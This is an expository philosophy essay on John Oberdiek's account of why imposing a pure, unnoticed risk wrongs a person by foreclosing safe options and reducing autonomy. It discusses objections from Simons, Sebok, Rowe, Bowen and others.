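# Imposing Risk as a Loss of Safe Options: John Oberdiek's Autonomy Account

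## Why a risk that harms no one needs explaining

The ethics of risk is the part of moral and legal philosophy that asks when one person may expose another to a chance of harm, and why doing so needs a justification at all. John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law at Rutgers University, worked out an answer to the second half of that question between 2009 and 2017, in two papers and the book *Imposing Risk*. On his view, exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if no injury, fear or disruption follows, because the risk takes safe options away from them and so reduces their autonomy. Philosophers and tort lawyers have argued with him about it ever since. (Tort law is the law of private wrongs and the compensation owed for them; negligence is its largest branch.)

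A man who has drunk too much drives home. He swerves as he passes several people on the pavement and comes very close to one of them, but he hits nobody. None of them notices him, so nobody takes fright, jumps aside or chooses a different route the next day. Most people would say that he did something wrong. It is harder to say whether he wronged the people he passed, since their evening went exactly as it would have if he had taken a taxi.

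He imposed a *pure risk* on them, which is a risk that never causes the harm it threatens and that the person exposed is unaware of, so it causes no fear or disruption either. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson earlier described "pure risk imposition" as imposing a risk of an unwanted outcome that may never come about. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, means much the same, provided that fear and disruption count as unwanted outcomes. He includes risks that people impose inadvertently as well as on purpose.

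Cases like this are deliberately artificial. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, uses an even simpler one, in which a woman he calls Shooter enters the room of her sleeping housemate, Target, and plays one round of Russian roulette with the gun pointed at her. No bullet fires, and Shooter never plays again. If Target heard about it the next morning, she might buy a lock, sleep at friends' houses or move out, all of which would be bad for her. But these harms would come from learning about the risk. If she never finds out, any complaint that remains must be about the risk itself.

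### Harming someone and wronging someone

Injury, death, property loss, distress and disruption are all *material harm* because they worsen a person's bodily, mental or practical condition. A pure risk, by definition, involves none of them. It might still wrong someone, because wronging a person is different from harming them.

Bowen adopts a common test for harm, on which an event harms a person if she is worse off, all things considered, than she would have been without it. A falling tree can harm people by this test, and so can justified self-defence. An attacker who ends up with a broken arm has been harmed but has no complaint. To wrong someone is to treat them in a way that gives them a complaint, and this can happen without any loss. Someone who reads your diary and puts it back exactly where it was has wronged you, though your life may go on just as before.

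Harm and wronging also need to be distinguished when nobody imposed the risk. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, describes a woman with a heart condition that severe stress could make fatal. She never experiences such stress and dies of something else, without ever learning of the condition. Nobody imposed the risk, so nobody wronged her, but it still makes sense to ask whether the condition was bad for her. In the drunk driver's case, it seems plausible from the start that he wronged somebody, but it is hard to find anything that was bad for anybody.

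Whether a risk is itself a harm matters for compensation, rights and defensive force. Rowe points out in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that a claimant in tort law can get compensation only for a foreseeable loss or harm, so if a risk were itself a harm, many more acts would demand compensation. Bowen adds that many theories measure a right's weight by the harm that violating it would do, and that most allow defensive force only in proportion to the harm it averts. If Shooter harms nobody by pulling the trigger when the chamber is empty, these theories need some other way to explain why Target's right against it is weighty, or why a visitor who happened to walk in may knock Shooter to the floor.

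This explains why people would like risk to be a harm, but doesn't show that it is one. Because people would like that conclusion, arguments for it should be treated with some care.

### Calling for justification

Tort theorists argue about what makes conduct careless, which is to say about which risks a person may not impose. In his 2012 paper, Oberdiek asks the more basic question of why imposing a risk on others needs justifying at all, which he thinks the literature has mostly overlooked. If imposing a risk were like humming in an empty room, which nobody ever has to justify, then no instance of it could be unjustified and negligence would be impossible. Anyone who believes that some people are negligent therefore already believes that imposing a risk can be impermissible, but they may not have a reason for believing it.

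An act *calls for justification* if it can be wrong and is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it. Such an act need not be wrong all things considered. An ambulance driver who speeds through a town exposes people on the pavement to some danger, so her driving calls for justification, but her patient's need for treatment justifies it. A drunk driver's journey also calls for justification, and he has none. The tort scholar Anthony Sebok, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, a site where legal academics discuss recent work, stresses that the claim is modest. A particular act of risking may turn out to be justified, the person may have an excuse, or the law may decline to attach liability to it, as it does with many other moral wrongs. An account of pure risk therefore has to explain why imposing a risk calls for justification at all, but it can leave open which risks people may run.

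### Two convictions that do not fit together

Oberdiek introduces the puzzle through two philosophers whose views conflict. James Griffin, in *Value Judgement* (1996), doubts that an act can matter morally apart from its effect on lives. Rahul Kumar, in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003), holds that a drunk driver wrongs the people he endangers whatever happens afterwards.

Each is easy to believe on its own. Griffin's doubt rests on the thought that morality is ultimately about how people fare, so a rule against conduct that affects nobody's life is pointless. If he is right, to talk about the wrongness of risking is to talk indirectly about the wrongness of harming, and a pure risk, which harms no one, has no wrongness to explain. Kumar's verdict is closer to how people speak. Someone who learned years later how close the car had come to hitting her could say to the driver, "You wronged me,"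 without seeming mistaken, even if she added that it had made no difference to her.

Kumar can say this because he does not locate the wrong in the act's effects. As a contractualist, he holds that an act is permissible if it is allowed by principles that no one affected could reasonably reject. On the version of his position that Rowe summarises, one person wrongs another by failing to treat her as someone to whom he owes a justification. The drunk driver fails to treat her this way when he drives past, even though the car misses her. Griffin's question still stands, though, because one can ask why he owes her a justification for something that does nothing to her, and repeating that he does is not much of an answer.

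It is unclear how far we can rely on the conviction that the driver wronged her. In Jotwell, Sebok takes the slow spread of "loss of a chance" in medical malpractice law, a doctrine that lets patients recover damages for a reduced chance of getting better, as a sign that the conviction is deeply held. But this is rather weak evidence about pure risk, because the patient in such a case has typically died or got worse, and the dispute is over how much of that harm the doctor should be held liable for. The parallel to the drunk driver would be a doctor who reduced a patient's chances when the patient got better anyway, and courts have been much less willing to accept claims of that sort.

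### A bad driver or a bad act

Oberdiek separates two judgements that people usually make together, one about an agent and the other about an act. He needs this distinction to answer the obvious objection that drunk driving matters morally because it might kill someone, and that there seems to be nothing else to explain.

Suppose two drivers each take a truck full of gasoline along the same road, at the same speed, to a town that needs the fuel. The first keeps to the speed limit because he does not want to burn anyone. The second would be pleased by a fire and keeps to the limit only because the police patrol the road. Both trips expose the houses along the way to the same risk and serve the same need, so if one is permissible, so is the other. Yet the second driver is open to criticism for his motives in a way the first is not. That criticism concerns his *culpability*, while the *permissibility*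 of the trip depends on the reasons there actually are for and against it. Oberdiek takes this distinction from T. M. Scanlon, who separates assessing a person's reasoning from assessing what the person does.

The drunk driver might have killed someone, and he should have considered that before he drove. Because he ignored the possibility, or noticed it and didn't care, he reasoned badly and is culpable. But Oberdiek holds that appealing to possible harm only identifies this fault in the driver's reasoning. It doesn't explain what was wrong with the drive, because the harm that was supposed to count against it never happened. On this account, all that happened to the woman on the pavement is that a careless man drove past her, which by itself gives her no complaint.

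This dismisses the obvious answer rather quickly. Asked why Shooter should not have pulled the trigger, most people would say that she could have killed Target, and they would mean it as an objection to pulling the trigger, not just to her state of mind. It also seems worse to impose a one-in-six chance of death than a one-in-six chance of a bruise, which is hard to explain if the threatened harm stops mattering once it fails to occur. A defender of the obvious answer could say that the same reason that counts against killing people also counts, with less weight, against risking their deaths. Oberdiek's position is stronger if we take him to be asking also what the risk did to the particular people who bore it. The defender's reply does not explain that, and someone who finds Griffin's doubt compelling will want an explanation.

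### Finkelstein's answer

One explanation is that the risk is itself a harm, as Finkelstein (2003) argued in *Is Risk a Harm?*. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. Other things being equal, they would rather not face a chance of harm, and thwarting that preference makes them worse off. Oberdiek objects that this argument fails whether we consult people's actual preferences or the ones they would have if they knew everything. Suppose someone has secretly wired a house with explosives, and the owner, unaware of this, wants to go in and sit down. If her actual preferences settle what is good for her, then being in the house is good for her, which is absurd, because people often want what is bad for them when they do not know the facts. If she knew everything, she would know whether the explosives were going to go off. She would object to the explosion if they were,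 and would have nothing to object to if they were not. From that standpoint, Oberdiek writes, "risk just disappears", except where the process is so truly random that even complete knowledge would leave the outcome open. He allows that someone might work out a notion of *sufficiently* informed preferences that leaves room for risk.

Bowen thinks that the preference view survives both objections but fails because of a third. Oberdiek allows that a person might know all about her situation beforehand without knowing how it will turn out, and Bowen thinks such cases are easy to find. Someone may know that her allergy flares up half the time and still not know whether this slice of cherry pie will make her ill. Satisfying a person's actual preferences may also be good in one respect and still be bad on balance. Bowen's third objection is that hardly anyone minds risk for its own sake. A man who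 wants snow in the mountains only because he hopes to ski gains nothing from the snow if he never goes. People likewise want not to be at risk because they want not to be hurt, and in a case of pure risk they are not hurt. Some people may dislike risk as such, but then roulette would harm only the sleepers who do, and what Shooter does to Target surely matters whichever kind of sleeper she is. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, sets out to revive the preference view while admitting that it is widely unpopular.

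### What is left to find

Fear and distress cannot explain what is wrong with the drive, because the people on the pavement felt neither. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, accepts that risk can be harmful through consequences such as distress, but finds that this covers only a narrow range of cases. The driver's state of mind cannot explain the wrong either, if the fault has to lie in the drive itself. And an explanation that depends on what the victim happens to want will excuse Shooter whenever Target does not have the relevant desire. The explanation still needs to identify something that the driver does to each person he endangers, whether or not she ever learns of it, and that is serious enough that he needs a reason for doing it.

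Oberdiek would rather not agree with Kumar that an act can wrong a person without affecting her life. He proposes what Jotwell reports as a "détente", in which Griffin can keep his demand for an effect on someone's life as long as a life is understood to include more than a body, property and a state of mind. The effect would then be a *nonmaterial harm*, a setback to an interest that need not change anything the person undergoes. Oberdiek has in mind people's interest in choosing among safe options. Whether a risk can set back that interest depends partly on whether risk is a fact about the world or an estimate from the available evidence.

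## The argument from a risk to a lost option

Oberdiek has to show that a risk which nobody notices, and which comes to nothing, still does something to the person who bears it. In numbered steps, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person's autonomy depends on her having a range of acceptable options.
2. Whether an option is acceptable depends partly on whether it is safe.
3. Imposing a risk on someone can make some of her options unsafe.
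4. So imposing a risk on someone can reduce her autonomy.
5. Reducing someone's autonomy is a nonmaterial harm to her, even if nothing she undergoes is any different.
6. An act of a kind that can harm people in this way calls for justification.
7. So imposing a risk calls for justification.

None of the steps mentions injury. The first two don't mention other people either, because they concern what anyone needs to live autonomously, and a falling rock could make an option unsafe as easily as a neighbour could.

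The word "can" in steps 3 and 4 limits the conclusion. Oberdiek grants in a footnote that some risks do not reduce a person's autonomy, such as a trap in a remote forest when she lives and works in a city. Yet in the same paper's abstract he describes the autonomy interest as "implicated whenever" one person imposes a risk on another, which sounds stronger. The two statements are consistent if the claim is about risking as a kind of act. Some instances reduce autonomy, so anyone about to impose a risk has to ask whether this one will. That is enough to make negligence possible, which is what Oberdiek set out to explain.

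### What Raz means by autonomy

Step 1 comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) defends political freedom by appeal to the value of personal autonomy. Raz describes an autonomous person as "part author of his own life" (quoted in Burra 2016, *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*). People achieve autonomy in this sense through the choices they make over a whole life, or a good part of one. Raz also uses the word for the three conditions that make this possible: the mental ability to reason and plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Oberdiek builds on the *adequate range* condition, which is that a choice is autonomous only if the person had enough valuable options.

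Raz uses two examples to explain what counts as an adequate range of options. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole he cannot climb out of, and he can decide only trivial things, such as when to eat and sleep. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her. Her decisions are momentous, but they are all about staying alive. Neither is autonomous. An adequate range must include both large choices, such as a career, and small ones, such as when to comb one's hair. It must also be varied enough for people to use the capacities they have an innate drive to use, such as movement and imagination. The options must be worth having too, so losing the chance to be cruel to animals does not reduce a person's autonomy.

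Burra reports that Raz also considers a person's options inadequate if all but one of them would probably end the life she has. This is close to Oberdiek's step 2, that an option must be reasonably safe to be acceptable, although Raz is describing an extreme case.

The Hounded Woman seems to be Raz's nearest example of a person at risk, but the example gives Oberdiek limited support. She knows about the animal. Suppose instead that it stalked her for years without her knowing and died without attacking. She could explore the island and think about whatever she liked, so Raz's complaint that she has no room in her mind for anything but survival would no longer apply. Her walks would still be dangerous, and Oberdiek needs that danger by itself to count against her autonomy. Raz's rule about options that would end one's life suggests that it does. But much of the example's force comes from the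 woman's fear and exhaustion, which a pure risk doesn't cause.

### Five paths and a trap

To explain how a risk could take an option away from someone who never learns of it, Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Suppose that five paths lead from Ana's house, including one to a lake and one to a village. One morning a neighbour hides a trap on the lake path that would break the leg of anyone who stepped in it. Ana goes to the village, as she had decided the night before. The neighbour removes the trap that evening, and Ana never hears of it.

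Nothing physically blocked the path, so she could have set off for the lake, but she could not have walked there and come back unhurt. Oberdiek therefore corrects his statement that the trap takes away the option of stepping there, adding that, more accurately, it "renders unacceptable the exercise of the option". The tort scholar Kenneth Simons quotes this passage in his Jotwell review of the book. *Foreclosing an option* in this sense means making it unacceptable to take because it has become dangerous, even if the person can still physically take it.

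In the 2012 paper Oberdiek also likens imposing a risk to attaching a sanction to an option. A law that fined people for walking by the lake would not hold anyone back by force either. The comparison is imperfect because a fine deters only people who know about it, and Ana does not know about the trap. So when Oberdiek calls the lake path unacceptable, he has to mean that there is a strong reason against taking it, whether or not Ana knows it. People do talk this way. A hiker who had watched the neighbour at work would shout to Ana that she couldn't go down there, and this would have been true even before she heard him.

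Suppose the neighbour also traps the orchard path, the path to the cottage and the path up the hill, one by one. Each morning Ana walks to the village and notices nothing. With all four traps in place, the village path is the only safe way out of the house, and she takes it by luck. Oberdiek thinks enough traps would leave a person with no autonomy at all. His view is most attractive in this case, because Ana has much less say over her morning than she supposes. She believes she is choosing among five walks, but four of them would put her in hospital.

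The example also separates Ana's overall chance of getting hurt from her chance of getting hurt if she takes a particular path. Suppose only the lake path has a trap, the trap is certain to catch anyone who goes that way, and there is a one-in-five chance that Ana will. Her overall chance of a broken leg is then 20%. If she dislikes the lake and would never go there, it is zero. But the lake path is equally dangerous in both cases, because an option's safety depends on the probability of harm *if she takes it*. The trap can therefore foreclose an option that she was never going to use, and a person's loss of safe options can be large even when her chance of getting hurt is small.

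A trap closes off a place, but Simons objects that Oberdiek wants to cover a much wider range of risks, including those from drunk drivers and careless manufacturers. Oberdiek's understanding of an option is broad enough to include them. He borrows the economist Amartya Sen's phrase "doings and beings" because how a person chooses to be matters to her autonomy as much as what she chooses to do. A badly made heater that may leak carbon monoxide makes being asleep at home unsafe, even though it doesn't block any path. Simons himself describes how a driver who weaves through traffic at speed restricts the driver next to him. A small turn of the wheel that would have been harmless a minute ago could now kill her, even if she hasn't noticed him.

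### Having enough options and having fewer

Raz's condition is a threshold, which a person's range of options either meets or does not. Raz called the question of how much is enough "an enormously difficult problem", but Ana meets the threshold with four safe walks, wherever it lies. She would probably meet it with one, since a morning's walk is closer in importance to combing one's hair than to choosing a career. The trap does not affect her work or her friendships. If autonomy required only meeting the threshold, neither one trap nor one drunk driver would affect it.

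Oberdiek therefore needs autonomy to come in degrees, so that a person who loses a valuable option becomes somewhat less autonomous even if she still has plenty. He commits himself to this when he writes that autonomy can shrink well before a person's options have narrowed to the one she takes. Raz leaves some room for this view. A person who is only part author of her life could presumably be author of more or less of it, and Raz elsewhere speaks of people controlling their destiny "to some degree". But Oberdiek goes further than Raz when he moves from the claim that nobody below a certain threshold is autonomous to the claim that every valuable option counts towards autonomy. Someone could accept everything Raz says and still reject that second claim.

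The philosopher Steven Wall gives an independent reason to take it. In *Autonomy and Options* he argues that adequacy is the wrong standard, at least if autonomy is part of what makes a life go well. Suppose that Henry already has an adequate range of options and that we could offer him another that would interest him. If we care about his autonomy, we have a reason to offer it, so an option can be valuable to a person who already has enough. If that is right, taking such an option away from Henry should also be a loss to him.

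But Wall rejects the idea that more options are always better, for reasons that complicate Oberdiek's account. Some options tempt people away from the life they want to lead. People have good reason to give up others, as they do when they marry. And different people need different options. A man who has built his life around a family farm may lose his autonomy if he can no longer farm, while his neighbour in the town would lose almost nothing. By this reasoning, Ana loses a good deal from the trap on the lake path if she has swum in the lake every morning for thirty years, and very little if she hates water.

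That is awkward for Oberdiek, who rejected Finkelstein's account partly because it made the harm of a risk depend on the victim's preferences. He can reply that an option's value does not depend *only* on what a person wants, and Wall agrees that the option's actual worth also matters. So Ana may lose something because of the trap even if she dislikes swimming. How much she loses will still vary with the life she has chosen, which seems to me an unavoidable drawback of using Raz's idea of autonomy.

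### What Ana could have done

The trap did not harm Ana by the usual test, since she would have walked to the village either way. Oberdiek compares her position with the one she *could* have been in, rather than the one she *would* have been in. Without the trap, she could have gone to the lake and come home safely.

Oberdiek's account still relies on a counterfactual, since we have to ask which options Ana would have had if the neighbour had stayed in bed. The usual test compares how her morning went with how it would have gone, and there is no difference. Oberdiek instead compares the range of safe options she had in each case, which is smaller when the neighbour imposes the risk. This change follows from Raz's idea of autonomy, on which whether a life is autonomous depends partly on what it might have been, as well as on how it actually went.

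Simons, who is critical of the account overall, finds this part of it very attractive in some circumstances. He adds an example from John Locke that Oberdiek does not discuss. A man wakes up in a room and gets into a conversation he enjoys, so he does not try to leave, but the door is locked. Locke says the man stays voluntarily but is "not at liberty not to stay". The man lacks something, though he neither notices nor minds. Wall makes a similar point about someone who deliberates over what she believes are several options and picks the best, when it was the only one she had. He thinks that if she learned this, she would judge that her choice had lacked something significant.

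Both examples support the claim that a person can lack options without knowing it. They give less support to the claim that danger removes options, because Locke's man could not have left at all, whereas Ana could have walked to the lake, though with some harm to her leg.

Oberdiek takes the term *open future* from Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Feinberg argued that children have some rights they can exercise only as adults, and that parents can violate these rights now by closing options before the child is old enough to choose. Parents who keep a daughter out of school may wrong her even if she grows up to be a contented farmer who would never have wanted to be an engineer. On Oberdiek's view, a risk narrows an adult's open future in the same way, so she is wronged when the option is closed, whether or not she ever tries to take it. The parallel is good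 on this point but weak on duration, because the girl's lack of schooling may close off careers for decades, while the neighbour's trap is gone by the evening.

### A life beyond body and mind

Even if the trap narrows Ana's range of options, Griffin would still ask what part of her life changed. Oberdiek answers by distinguishing three aspects of a life. Her *experiential* life consists of what she feels, thinks and perceives, and her *biological* life consists of what happens in her body. Neither changes when the neighbour sets the trap. Oberdiek argues that the change is in what he calls her *normative* life, which includes the options she can acceptably take.

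Suppose an official cancels a nurse's licence by mistake while she is on holiday and restores it before she gets back. She feels nothing, and her health is the same. But it is a fact about her life that for a week she was not permitted to work as a nurse.

As Rowe notes, the distinction draws on Thomas Nagel's remark in his essay *Death* that a man's life includes much that happens outside the boundaries of his body and his mind. Betrayal and deception are the usual examples. A husband whose wife successfully deceives him for forty years may be happy throughout, but many people would still say his life went worse for it.

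Nagel's remark allows for Oberdiek's claim but does not establish it. A marriage or a reputation is part of someone's life, but it does not follow that the safety of the lake path is. The deceived husband also cares a great deal about his marriage, which is part of why people agree that the deception is bad for him, whereas Ana may never have thought about the lake path.

In step 5, Oberdiek also treats the loss as a harm. He again relies on Feinberg, this time on his account of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. Rowe explains that Feinberg separates interests in particular goals, such as professional success, from *welfare interests*, which have to be secure before anyone can pursue goals at all. Health and freedom from coercion are welfare interests. Having enough safe options seems to be another, since Ana needs some safe way out of her house whatever she wants to do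 with her day.

A passage from Raz, which Penner quotes in *Taking Raz Seriously*, provides further support. Raz says that damaging someone's property harms the owner because it "diminishes his opportunities", and that injury likewise reduces what a person is able to do. If a broken leg is bad for Ana partly because she can't walk to the lake for two months, then making the lake path too dangerous to use should be bad for her in that respect, even though her leg is fine. But the passage doesn't fully support Oberdiek's claim, because Raz is writing about people who have lost property or been injured. He adds that a harm may also consist in frustrating projects someone has already taken up, but none of Ana's projects suffered.

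### The trapper's intention

People who hear about the trap may well condemn the neighbour because he set out to catch someone, before they have thought about options. Simons argues in Jotwell that much of the analogy's force comes from this intention, and that most careless people have no such aim. A woman who drives too fast may only want to arrive sooner. She has no wish to limit anyone's freedom, but the risk she imposes may still be impermissible.

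He tests the analogy with two cases. In one, X lays a trap to confine P, and there is a 10% chance that P will fall into it. In the other, Y digs a ditch all the way around P. Y does not know that P is there, but he reasonably should have looked, and would have found out if he had. There is an 80% chance that P will fall into the ditch, which would confine him just as badly and for just as long. P is unaware of the danger in both cases. If what matters is P's range of options, Y has restricted P's autonomy far more than X has. But only X laid a trap, so Simons concludes that trap-laying is a somewhat misleading illustration of Oberdiek's theory.

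The ditch surrounds P, so every way out is dangerous, whereas the trap is in only one place. Even if the chance of falling in were 10% in both cases, the ditch would foreclose more of P's options.

Oberdiek can accept all of this. Simons himself grants that Oberdiek's real concern is the effect on other people's options, not what the risk-imposer intends. The answer also fits Oberdiek's distinction between permissibility and culpability, on which X's wish to confine P makes X a worse man without making P's situation worse. The analogy still works without the intention. If the neighbour had set his trap for wolves ten years ago and forgotten about it, the lake path would be just as dangerous for Ana, and he should still have gone back and removed it. We may blame him less than a man who was trying to catch her, but it would be odd to say that his forgetting made the path acceptable.

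If only the effect on options matters, Ana loses as much to a sinkhole on the lake path as to a trap. Wall would accept this, or something close to it, since he argues that whether an obstacle comes from other people or from nature matters less to the value of a person's options than many philosophers think. But nobody owes Ana a justification for a sinkhole. An account of wrongful risking has to explain why it matters that a person closed the option, even if the person's intention does not matter.

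### Authority over another person's life

On Oberdiek's explanation, someone who imposes a risk asserts authority over another person's life. The neighbour has settled which of Ana's walks will be safe, and that was not up to him. The claim fits Raz's talk of authorship, because if Ana is to be part author of her life, other people cannot freely decide which of its possibilities stay open.

It also helps with step 6, the move from a lost option to a need for justification. People often take options away from others without owing them a justification. Someone who buys the last ticket to a concert takes an option away from the next person in the queue. Wall makes the general point with his example of a family farmer, whose interest in continuing to farm does not by itself give him a claim against competitors who drive him out of business. If Oberdiek relied only on the loss of options, he would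 have to explain why the trap needs justification when buying the ticket does not. He can now say that the ticket was there for anyone to buy, while Ana's safety on her own path was not the neighbour's to take away.

This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend less on the adequate-range condition. Raz deals with relations between people mainly under *independence*, the condition that rules out coercion and manipulation. In a passage that Penner quotes, he calls independence a "separate dimension" of autonomy, and he holds that it cannot be reduced to the others. Burra describes the loss of options as secondary in Raz's theory of freedom, because one person can invade another's autonomy by manipulating her without removing any options. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a chapter on the same part of Raz's book, also argues that his account is deeply relational, perhaps more than other readers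 have appreciated. Careless drivers neither coerce nor manipulate anyone, so Oberdiek cannot base his case on independence as Raz describes it. He combines a loss of options, which need not involve another person, with a claim about authority, which does.

The combination makes the reply to Simons somewhat harder to defend, because "asserting authority" sounds deliberate, and a man who has forgotten his wolf trap is asserting nothing. The phrase is better read as describing what he has done rather than what he had in mind. A guest who mistakenly leaves a party in someone else's coat still treats it as his own. In the same way, the drunk driver treats the safety of people on the pavement as his to decide, even if he never thinks about them.

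In *Imposing Risk*, Oberdiek (2017) holds that most modern risks are a moral matter because people create them. Disease and natural disaster have always threatened people, he writes in the introduction, but we largely create and control the dangers of cars, chemicals and construction sites. This explains why his question is about *imposing* risk and why he can set aside Ana's sinkhole, but it doesn't show that the builder or the driver asserts authority over anyone.

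### From the 2009 paper to the book

The trap appears in all three of Oberdiek's works on the subject. He first used it in *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009), where, by Rowe's account, he already held that a pure risk can be a harm. In that paper he also discusses which risks reduce a person's autonomy and which are too remote to do so. In his 2012 paper he refers readers back to that discussion and takes up the more basic question of why risking calls for justification.

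*Imposing Risk* (2017) puts these pieces in a different order. In its table of contents, a chapter with the same title as the 2012 paper comes before one called "A right against risking", although Oberdiek had published on the right three years before that paper. The order matches the view of rights that Simons finds in the book, on which a right is the conclusion of a moral argument and not a premise in it. Ana's interest in safe options gives the neighbour a reason not to set his trap. Whether she has a *right* that he not set it depends on how that reason weighs against any opposing reasons.

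For the same reason, Oberdiek rejects the distinction many philosophers draw between *violating* a right, which is wrong, and merely *infringing* it, which may be justified. If rights are conclusions of the argument, a justified risk breaches no right. An ambulance driver needs a good reason to speed, but if she has one, the people on the pavement have no right that she slow down. Like Kumar, Oberdiek uses contractualism to decide which risks are justified.

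Two earlier chapters on the nature of risk affect step 3, the claim that imposing a risk makes options unsafe. In them Oberdiek argues for *evidence-relative risk*, the probability of harm that a reasonable person would estimate from the available evidence. He adds a duty to investigate with reasonable care before acting, so a driver cannot make her journey less risky by refusing to check her brakes. In a phrase Simons quotes, Oberdiek calls his position "epistemic contractualism", meaning that people must describe the risks they impose in a way they could justify to those who bear them. The neighbour's trap, by contrast, is on the lake path whatever anyone believes, and a reasonable person may have good evidence of a trap on a path that has none.

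## Whether a probability can close an option

Traps suit Oberdiek's argument because a working trap hurts whoever steps on it. Most risks are less certain to cause harm. The people the drunk driver passed, for example, could have stood almost anywhere on the pavement and probably would not have been hurt. If imposing risks in general forecloses options, a mere probability of harm must be enough to make an option unacceptable. Whether it is enough depends on what a probability of harm is.

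### A reasonable person's estimate

On a *subjective* account of probability, the size of a risk is how strongly the person acting believes that harm will follow. On an *objective* account, it does not depend on anyone's beliefs and is usually a relative frequency, the proportion of similar cases in which the harm occurs. Simons explains in Jotwell why Oberdiek accepts neither account as it stands.

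Oberdiek calls purely subjective probability "suitably practical but insufficiently normative". It is practical because people can act on their beliefs, but it makes the risk of a journey depend on what the driver believes. A driver who has had six drinks and sincerely thinks he is driving well would then impose hardly any risk, and nobody could fault him for ignoring the evidence.

Relative frequencies have the opposite defect, because of the *reference-class problem*. A frequency is always relative to some class, and every event belongs to countless classes. Simons gives the example of a man's chance of dying in a car crash. The man is an American male, but he may also be an actor born in Indiana and a regular smoker. Each class has its own death rate, and the statistics don't determine which rate is *his* chance of dying. Tort lawyers face the same problem when they argue about what a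 person could have foreseen. A railway employee who pushes a passenger onto a train could hardly foresee injuring someone far down the platform. If we describe the passenger as a man carrying dynamite, the injury becomes easy to foresee, although the push is the same.

Oberdiek's evidence-relative risk, a reasonable person's estimate, lies between the two. It is stricter than the subjective account, since the drunk driver's confidence no longer counts, but less demanding than judging people by how things turned out. Oberdiek argues against Thomson's view that the actual facts, known only afterwards, settle what someone ought to have done. His reason is that a moral rule has to guide people while they are still deciding. As Rowe notes, a reasonable person may still base her estimate on frequencies where she has them.

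### The gravest description

A reasonable person still has to choose a reference class. Oberdiek holds that people must give a risk its gravest description, because they must be able to justify the description to whoever bears the risk. His example is coal mining in West Virginia. Suppose that one miner in 1,000 dies in an accident each year, compared with one in 50,000 of all the people who live in coal country. A miner belongs to both groups, so both figures are true of him. But a mine owner who quoted him the second figure would obscure his danger by averaging it over thousands of people who never go underground, so under Oberdiek's rule the owner must quote the first.

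Simons agrees about the miner but doubts that the rule settles much else. Miners who are inattentive, in poor health, or choose not to use safety equipment run a higher risk than miners in general, so it is unclear whether the owner should use one of their figures instead. If he always has to take the graver description, he could keep narrowing the class until it contained only the miners who will die this year, whose death rate is 100%. He would then be judging the mine by the actual facts, which is the standard Oberdiek rejects.

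The reasonable person can prevent some of this narrowing. The owner cannot know who will be distracted next March, though he may have medical records that show who has bad lungs. The miner who refuses to wear a mask is a harder case, because the owner may know who he is. Whether the owner must count the extra danger as a risk he imposes depends on who ought to bear the consequences of the refusal, which more evidence would not settle. So the size of a risk depends partly on a moral judgement. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, in *Risk Harm Interests Rights*, likewise denies that ordinary facts or scientific knowledge alone can settle how large a risk one person has imposed on another.

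This complicates Oberdiek's argument. He wants the loss of an option to explain why imposing a risk calls for justification. But to find out whether Ana has lost the lake path, we may first have to ask which description of the risk her neighbour could justify to her. The argument is not strictly circular, since justifying a description is different from justifying an act, but part of the moral reasoning would then come before the loss that was meant to explain it.

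Simons also doubts the rule because it depends on distinguishing the people who impose risks from the people who bear them, and most drivers do both. Oberdiek favours the grave description because the person at risk is the more vulnerable party, but this reason applies much better to a pedestrian who never drives than to two motorists.

### How dangerous is a closed path?

Sebok objects in Jotwell that it is a metaphor to say risk limits options. He argues that in some cases of pure risk, the wrongdoer leaves the victim with as many choices as before and only makes an unwanted result more likely.

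Oberdiek can partly answer this, since he never claimed that a foreclosed option physically disappears. But a reliable trap makes the lake path unacceptable by making injury certain. If injury is less than certain, he needs to explain when an option stops being acceptable.

Suppose Ana's neighbour removes his one reliable trap and hides a faulty one on each of her five paths. Whichever path she takes, she will step on its trap and have a 20% chance of a broken leg. If an option closes once that chance reaches 10%, Ana has lost all five paths and has no acceptable way out of the house. If it closes at 25%, she has lost none. The reliable trap closed exactly one path on either standard. With a cut-off, her loss therefore depends heavily on where we set it, and it is hard to see what could justify setting it at one point and not slightly higher or lower.

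It seems more plausible that options close by degrees. Each faulty trap then takes away a fifth of a path, and the five together take about as much from Ana as one reliable trap would. This fits Oberdiek's comparison of risks with sanctions, because a walk with a one-in-five chance of a fine is still an option, though a worse one than a walk with no such risk. But accepting this view means conceding Sebok's point about number, since Ana still has five walks, each worse than before. Oberdiek can concede this if he stops describing the loss as a shorter list of options and explains why having worse options makes a person less autonomous. He can probably explain this for serious dangers. If every way out of the house might cripple her, Ana has little real choice about how to spend her morning, even if none of the traps is certain to work.

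### A blank in the cylinder

Sebok accepts that the danger is real but doubts that it closes any option. Rowe argues that the autonomy account fails at an earlier point, because the risk itself does nothing to the person who bears it on either of the two kinds of probability. He begins with probabilities that depend on belief or evidence.

Adam is sitting on a park bench. Beth, whom he has not noticed, aims a six-shooter at him, meaning to kill him. She reasonably believes that she has loaded one live bullet and left five chambers empty, but the cartridge is a blank. She pulls the trigger. She estimated that Adam had a one-in-six chance of dying, and a reasonable person with her evidence would have agreed. In fact he had no chance of dying, because the blank would not have hurt him even if it had gone off.

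Rowe has no doubt that Beth acts wrongly, but he disputes that the *risk* set back any interest of Adam's. The risk existed only in Beth's mind, as a credence, or degree of belief, and "a credence itself cannot plausibly set back anything". He calls this the interference objection. He considers the reply that Adam's interest in having safe options is nonmaterial, so nothing needs to make contact with it. He thinks this reply doesn't help, because a belief in someone else's head cannot make a bench defective in the way a trap makes a path defective. If Adam noticed the gun, the bench might seem to become unsafe for him, but the risk would then no longer be pure.

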